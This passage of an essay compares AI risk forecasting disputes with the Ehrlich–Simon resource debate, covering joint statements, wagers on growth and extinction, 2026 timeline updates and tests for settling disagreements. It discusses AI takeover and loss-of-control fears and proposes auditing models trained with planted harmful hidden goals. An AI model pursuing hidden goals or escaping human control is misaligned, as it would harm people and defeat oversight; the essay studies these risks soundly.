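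At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two sides rewrote until both could sign it. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Their statement has eleven points. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and would soon do as well as experts on most existing tests, though it might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, in 2029. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that the world would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years.

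They also agreed on much policy. Both sides held that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let today's systems control anything critical. They agreed that companies should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. Their reasons differed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to be useful, while "AI 2027" predicts that such controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people.

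The two groups still disagreed about what limits progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, and expected progress to speed up greatly once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI would require long experience of the real world, which laboratory improvements could not speed up. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

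Both sides predicted much the same for the next few years, so events in those years could do little to settle their dispute, however carefully they chose their questions. Their shared predictions could also be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. If that forecast failed, both sides would need to explain why.

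### Two bets on economic output

On 15 and 16 August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made a bet with Andrew Ho and Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side staked $60,000, with $10,000 from MacAskill and $25,000 each from Albanie and Cohen. The other side staked $240,000, with $40,000 from Moll and $200,000 from Ho.

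The fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is p, where:

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000, so p = 20%

Under the terms, growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound after a slump does not qualify. Output per head normally grows by about 2% a year. In the United States, it last grew by 15% in a year during the Second World War.

The odds are only a rough guide to what the bettors believe, because money may be worth less to people who are already much richer. If a dollar is worth half as much to MacAskill's side after explosive growth as it would be otherwise, the bet is worthwhile for them only if they think the probability of such growth is above 33%. For the same reason, Moll and Ho might accept these terms even if they put the probability slightly above 20%.

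The bet is a good test of whether AI will soon transform the American economy, but it provides almost no evidence about danger, since growth of 15% could come with safe or dangerous AI. MacAskill's side could also be right about what AI can do and still lose, if governments slowed its development or firms took until 2035 to reorganise around it.

Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, covers disasters as well as rapid growth. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky can expect a gain only if his chance of winning is above about 17%. Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, and at 3% a year it would less than double.

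Caplan, who is judging the bet, has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as the output of factories that AI systems might run in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky believes he would have lost a similar bet in every previous 20-year period, so a win for him would be striking evidence that something unprecedented had happened.

A win for Karnofsky would not be clear evidence about AI, however, because the bet's wording does not mention AI. He would also win if a nuclear war halved output. Since either feast or famine would win him the bet, it tests his belief that the next 20 years will be extreme but leaves open whether they will be good or bad, and two people who both expect an extreme outcome could still disagree about whether to fear it.

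### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Karnofsky would win the bet as worded if AI killed everyone, but he could not collect. The rules cancel the payment if either man dies and leave the verdict to a backup judge, who would also be dead. A pessimist therefore has no reason to make an ordinary bet on extinction, because he could lose money but never win any.

A pessimist who wins a bet on the end of the world cannot collect, so one solution is to pay him first. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if such AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

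This arrangement is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could instead borrow $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 rather than $200, and the bank would also go unpaid if the world ended. The bank loan would be better for him however pessimistic he is. Anyone who expects the world to end can already bet on it by borrowing and spending.

The terms are also weak evidence of someone's beliefs unless they think disaster is likely and soon. Suppose someone values a future dollar as highly as a present one, provided people are still alive to spend it. A 50% chance of extinction within 13 years would justify paying about 5.5% annual interest on an advance. The joint study's concerned group put the risk at 20% by 2100, which justifies only about 0.3% a year, and the panel's 2% by 2050 justifies less than 0.1%. Ordinary differences in patience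 and creditworthiness change interest rates by much more than that.

The pessimist may also be unable to repay the money, since he benefits only if he spends it. If he has to set aside $200 as security, he gains nothing from the advance. The public also never sees a pessimist win. Survival to 2030 would count against someone who had given extinction a 50% chance by then, but hardly at all against someone who had given it 2%.

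These problems are less serious for bets on disasters that would leave people alive and courts working. Two people could bet on whether an AI system will cause a million deaths, or on a question like the one about dangerous abilities. They would first have to agree on what counts and on what each outcome implies about extinction.

### Who changed their minds in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in both directions as evidence came in. When "AI 2027" appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By the time of the joint statement, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%.

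They then moved their dates earlier again. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo changed his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The large change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given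 less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. Several extrapolation methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most relied on the same few years of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

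Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind this change. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR also thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about a single company, although METR was able to publish its main conclusions and show where Anthropic had made cuts.

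Other forecasts moved as well. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told readers of the website Defense One that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect it by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz, a writer long worried about AI, put the chance that AI could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting. He also complained that many were only now accepting what AI companies had been saying for months. If he is right, the METR report changed minds partly because it came from outside the companies, even though much of it repeated what they had already claimed.

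The experts on the Institute's panel gave their forecasts in spring, before METR's report, and some of the forecasts were already becoming outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

Nearly all these updates are about speed. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is the clearest example of someone who changed his estimate of danger. In September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Mowshowitz reports that by November he thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and was calling for a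 pause.

Christiano's fear of an early takeover could have grown because he expects powerful AI sooner, because he thinks it more dangerous, or both. The two beliefs combine like this:

chance of catastrophe by 2030 = chance of powerful AI by 2030 × chance of catastrophe by 2030 if it arrives

Suppose a concerned expert thinks powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 0.1%. Both read METR's report and raise their chance of powerful AI by 2030 from 10% to 50%. The concerned expert's forecast of catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%, and the sceptic's from 0.01% to 0.05%. Both have responded sensibly to the report and agree on how likely powerful AI is by 2030, but the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe has grown from about 2 percentage points to about 10.

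Faster progress can also make AI more dangerous, because it leaves less time to solve alignment. Lifland and colleagues use this argument to support a pause, and a sceptic who found it convincing would have to raise the 0.1% too. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast many of the risks under different scenarios of AI progress. Comparing their answers for slow and rapid progress gives a partial estimate of how much danger they think speed itself adds.

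## How far the resource dispute resembles the AI dispute

Several writers have used Ehrlich's record against people who warn about AI. Pessimists Archive, in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), pairs his sentences with similar ones by Eliezer Yudkowsky and asks how long the world would have to survive before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong. Recht, a computer scientist, thinks World3 made Ehrlich's rough calculations look rigorous, and that charts of AI progress now do the same for people who extrapolate an exponential curve to human extinction (*The Doom Franchise*, 2026). Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) places Ehrlich and Yudkowsky in a century of predictions that technology would soon destroy civilisation, starting with fears about modern weapons after the First World War.

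The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", rejects this way of arguing on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He says that one false alarm is not evidence about the next, and that people also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He admits that his own side sometimes argues this way too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy the day before Leo Szilard saw how a chain reaction could release it. Neither that story nor Ehrlich's errors show whether superintelligence is possible or safe.

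One part of the comparison is the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* recounts that the World Bank made its help to India in the 1970s conditional on more sterilisations. Pessimists Archive likens this to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, and adds that slowing AI would delay new medicines. These are good reasons to demand strong evidence before taking drastic measures, but they don't show whether the forecasts are true.

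### The argument from failed forecasts

A careful sceptic would argue that alarm among respected experts is weak evidence, because they raise the alarm whether or not the danger is real. This is a better argument than saying that AI must be safe because the famines predicted for the 1970s never came. Landau-Taylor describes how such alarm could arise regardless of the real danger. Intellectuals describe a disaster that is possible in principle, and some then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Journalists and novelists leave out the caveats, and the public is eager for such stories. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest without anyone admitting a mistake.

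Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts raise the alarm about 90% of real dangers and 5% of imaginary ones. By Bayes' theorem, an outsider who gave a danger a 2% chance of being real should raise that to 27% on hearing the alarm. If experts instead raise the alarm about 60% of imaginary dangers, the outsider should go only to 3%. Failed resource forecasts suggest that false alarms are common, so an outsider can learn less from the mere fact that experts are worried. But the failures don't weaken an argument or experiment that the outsider can examine directly. Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each prediction on its merits.

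*Red teaming existential risk from AI* gives another reason to limit experts' authority. A doctor reads a scan better than a child does, but may be no better at foreseeing an apocalypse more than a decade away. Some AI warnings concern a much nearer future. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a perhaps 20% chance that misaligned AI would disrupt or end ordinary life within a year.

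A past failure also matters more if the new forecast repeats its mistake. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) makes this point about Ehrlich's own later warnings. The concerned AI forecasters are different people, but many of them assume that alignment researchers will not solve the problem in time, as Ehrlich assumed about farmers and plant breeders.

Ehrlich's defenders reply that he was unlucky. A character in Alexander's dialogue says that famine was the natural continuation of the trends, and that few forecasters thought a Green Revolution possible. On a forum for effective altruists, joelmcguire asks whether someone else would have bred better wheat if Norman Borlaug had not. If averting famine depended on one man, Ehrlich's failed prediction is weak evidence of how reliably people solve such problems. But several teams of breeders were at work, and Ehrlich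 overlooked a solution that was already spreading.

### Which past warnings to count

Landau-Taylor's essay describes eight popular fears that preceded AI: war with modern weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. None has destroyed civilisation. A simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of a first success after n failures:

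1 / (n + 2)

After eight failed warnings, this rule gives 10%. The rule is crude, since it treats the cases as independent and starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, but 10% is far above the 0.12% that the sceptics in the joint study gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100. The rule would give their figure only after about 830 failed warnings. The sceptics therefore need other reasons for their confidence, such as their view that killing every human would be very hard.

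Several of the eight predictions may not count as failures. Landau-Taylor includes pollution, although he says most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. The three nuclear predictions describe the effects of a large nuclear war, which has not happened. Leaving out these four raises Laplace's estimate to 17%. Global warming is also still under way, though few climate scientists ever predicted that it would end civilisation.

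The record looks different if the class includes warnings of lesser disasters.

| Class of warning | False alarm | Warning that proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will soon end civilisation | Bombing, as people feared in the 1930s | None |
| Millions will soon die | Famine in the 1970s | World war, as Friedrich Engels predicted in 1887 |
| A product is dangerous | Violent video games | Leaded petrol, as the doctor Alice Hamilton argued in 1925 |
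| Stronger newcomers will displace us | British fears of a German invasion before 1914 | The Shawnee leader Tecumseh's warnings about American settlers |

A sceptic will tend to choose the first class, and a member of the concerned camp the last. Alexander says that anyone who argues from false alarms should first show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. Even single cases can be hard to classify. Some rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander thinks they were right, though people cite the old fear of coffee as a silly panic.

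The first class has a further problem, because if a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it. Survivors will find a record without extinctions whether the risk was 1% or 50%, an effect that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of low risk, because humanity was more likely to survive if the risk was low. This dispute is unsettled, so a record without extinctions is a poor basis for great confidence that the risk is low.

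Ehrlich does not have the same excuse, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it. Its absence therefore counts fully against his forecast. Forecasts of other disasters that leave survivors can be tested in the same way, and they provide the best evidence of how well experts judge danger. That evidence is still skewed towards societies that survived, because peoples who lost their land or most of their population left fewer records of what their members had foreseen.

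Continued survival would not quickly settle the AI dispute either. In the joint study, one group put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. If the century ends safely, an outsider who began by trusting both groups equally should still give the concerned group's view a 44% chance of being right, because that group also thought survival likely. Pessimists Archive's question about when to admit error is therefore fair to ask of Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, but less fair to ask of most of the concerned camp.

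### Where the two disputes are alike

Both disputes combine questions that need separate answers. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides the case for catastrophe into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People could survive if technical barriers stop progress, governments ban the research, AI systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones.

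Both groups in the joint study expected powerful AI by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about the last two possibilities. Someone slightly more than 96% confident that each of these safeguards would work even if the other failed would put the chance of catastrophe, once powerful AI exists, at roughly 0.13%, the sceptics' estimate. Someone 52% confident in each would put it at 23%, the concerned group's estimate. That is a large disagreement, but confidence in each safeguard is easier to investigate than a single probability of catastrophe.

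The camps also start from opposite default assumptions, as ecologists and economists do. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) expects each generation of AI to be more intelligent than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this just before AI reaches human level. Pinker, a psychologist, holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. Each treats his own view as the default and expects the other to disprove it.

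Recht is right that both groups of pessimists extend trends past the data, but Simon did too, and his forecasts of cheaper food and longer lives did well. AI forecasters who extended trends have also done well so far. Alexander recalls that in 2022 some AI models could not reliably add one trophy to two, and that Pinker doubted larger models would fix such failures. Larger models did fix them, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The weak step in the AI pessimists' argument is from a trend in what AI can do to a conclusion about what it would do to people. Ehrlich took a similar step when he drew an unreliable conclusion about famine from a reliable trend in population.

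In both disputes, the pessimists also expect conditions to look good until shortly before the disaster. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, summarises the darker ending of "AI 2027", in which AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before killing everyone in 2030. In overshoot, similarly, growth continues past sustainable limits before the collapse. A prosperous decade is therefore weak evidence against either group. This gives the pessimists an excuse that is hard to refute but may be correct.

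### Where they differ

The biggest difference is how people would learn of the danger. A copper shortage raises the price, which rewards anyone who can relieve it, but a dangerous AI system may produce no such signal. Its owner earns money from what it can do, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought it. Companies have a reason to fix faults that annoy customers or bring lawsuits, but much less reason to look for a fault that stays hidden until the system is very powerful.

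In this respect AI is more like the ozone layer or the Newfoundland cod than copper. Simon's success with metals is therefore a poor guide to AI, and the mixed record of warnings about unpriced parts of nature is a better one. The cod population collapsed, but governments protected the ozone layer without relying on prices.

Professional training explains less of the AI dispute than of the resource dispute. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more, but many put it lower. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest award for the same line of research, yet Hinton and Bengio fear a catastrophe and LeCun does not.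 Discipline still plays some part, since most of the sceptics in the joint study were not AI specialists.

Evidence about AI also arrives much faster. A commodity cycle can take 20 years to reach its peak, whereas companies release new AI models every few months. Some forecasts of danger can also be tested quickly. If Shlegeris gave the same 20% every year for five years and nothing happened, he would have been wrong or fairly lucky, because a 20% annual risk leaves only a 33% chance of five years without the event.

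The camps' attitudes to technology do not match those in the resource dispute. Alexander's remark about progress levelling off closely resembles Simon's answer to people who said that the Earth is finite. Pinker, who stresses what intelligence cannot do, sounds more like an ecologist on this point. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) trace both extinction and unprecedented abundance to the same starting point, AI that can do all economically valuable work. Ehrlich and Simon shared no such starting point, because Ehrlich doubted that technology could keep up.

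Simon was optimistic both about how fast invention would advance and about how well people would cope with problems. In the AI dispute, the concerned camp shares his expectation of fast invention, while the sceptics share his confidence that people will cope. His successes therefore give both camps some support.

The difference Recht finds most troubling is that AI companies are spending enormous sums to build what the forecasts describe, so he calls "AI 2027" a design document rather than a forecast. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's warnings inspired some of those companies' founders. By contrast, nobody was trying to bring about the famines that Ehrlich forecast. If Recht is right, accurate forecasts of AI's progress partly reflect companies' ability to carry out their plans, which makes them weaker evidence that the forecasters understand the dangers.

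### Five tests for evidence that could settle a dispute

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate but agreed that bets are useful if they concern verifiable predictions. The history of the resource bets suggests that this is not enough. None of these writers proposes the following five tests, which are an attempt to draw lessons from the bets' failures:

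1. The two camps predict different results.
2. The measure follows the mechanism in dispute.
3. The period is long enough for that mechanism to work.
4. Luck is small compared with the expected effect.
5. Each side says beforehand what it would conclude from each result.

The third test comes from what Our World in Data considers the main flaw of the 1980 bet, which ran for only ten years although the two views behind it were about the long run. The last test comes from what happened after the bet. Bauch writes in *The Bomb That Never Went Off* that Ehrlich posted his cheque and immediately argued in print that the bet had measured the wrong thing.

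The table applies the tests to that bet, the 15 trends Ehrlich and Schneider offered to bet on in 1995, and the August 2026 bet on American growth, whose terms Marginal Revolution published. The scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Test | Metals, 1980 | 15 trends, 1995 | Growth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | Partly: the odds differed only modestly | Mostly no: Simon's view also implied several of the trends | Yes on speed, no on danger |
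| Right mechanism | Partly: prices reflect scarcity but omit ecosystems | Partly: many measured pressure on nature rather than harm to people | Partly: output shows AI's economic effect but not its safety |
| Long enough | No: ten years is shorter than many price cycles | Partly: the trends were measurable, but later harm was not | Mostly: a boom in 2035 would come too late |
| Little luck | No: recession and the tin cartel affected prices | Mostly: many of the trends move slowly | Yes: 15% is over seven times normal growth |
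| Conclusions agreed | No | No | No: the terms cover only payment |

The growth bet does best, largely because it covers a narrower question. It could settle whether AI will transform the American economy by 2033, and the loser would find it hard to blame chance. A bet on the 15 trends would depend less on luck than the metals bet, but it does worse on the first test.

Recht would doubt that passing all five tests could end a political dispute. He cites the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that when scientists want to disagree, new data give them more to argue about. Ehrlich's reaction in 1990 fits this argument. However, climate economists became more worried as evidence accumulated, and governments acted on the ozone layer within 15 years of the first warning. The fifth test cannot force anyone to be honest, but it lets others see when someone later changes their story.

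### A better question for each dispute

For resources, the two camps could ask whether producing a fixed basket of metals and energy will take more labour, equipment and fuel in 2036–2045 than it did in 2016–2025. Statisticians would have to include everything producers buy from other firms, which Barnett and Morse left out. The limits view implies that poorer deposits will raise the total, while the adaptation view implies that invention will lower it. Measuring inputs instead of prices and averaging over ten years would remove much of the effect of booms and cartels.

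Suppose these inputs have a 70% chance of rising if the limits view is right, and a 15% chance if the adaptation view is right. An ecologist who was 90% confident in the limits view should drop to 76% if the inputs fell, compared with 86% after the fall in metal prices in the earlier example. An economist who was 10% confident in the limits view should go up to 34% if the inputs rose. Before the count began, the ecologist would agree in writing to stop citing metals and energy as evidence of limits if the inputs fell, and the economist to stop citing them as proof of adaptation if the inputs rose. Fisheries, soils and species would need a separate question.

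For AI, the useful question is how dangerous systems are at a given level of ability, since the camps already agree on much about speed. Developers could train some AI systems to pursue harmful hidden goals and mix them with ordinary systems. Independent auditors would then search all of them without knowing which were which, and record whether they found harmful goals that nobody had planted more or less often as systems became more capable. Only rounds in which the auditors caught at least 90% of the planted goals would count, so that a low figure for unplanted goals could not simply mean that the auditors had missed them. Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025, in which three of four teams found the planted goal.

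The concerned camp should expect such goals to persist or become more common, while the sceptics should expect them to become rarer as engineers fix them like other faults. New models would provide results within a year or two, and testing many systems from several companies would reduce the role of luck. The test's main weakness is that planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Yudkowsky would also object that the real test is the first system too powerful to switch off, when alignment has to work the first time. A good record with weaker systems should still reassure him somewhat, unless he can explain beforehand why that success would not carry over to more powerful ones.
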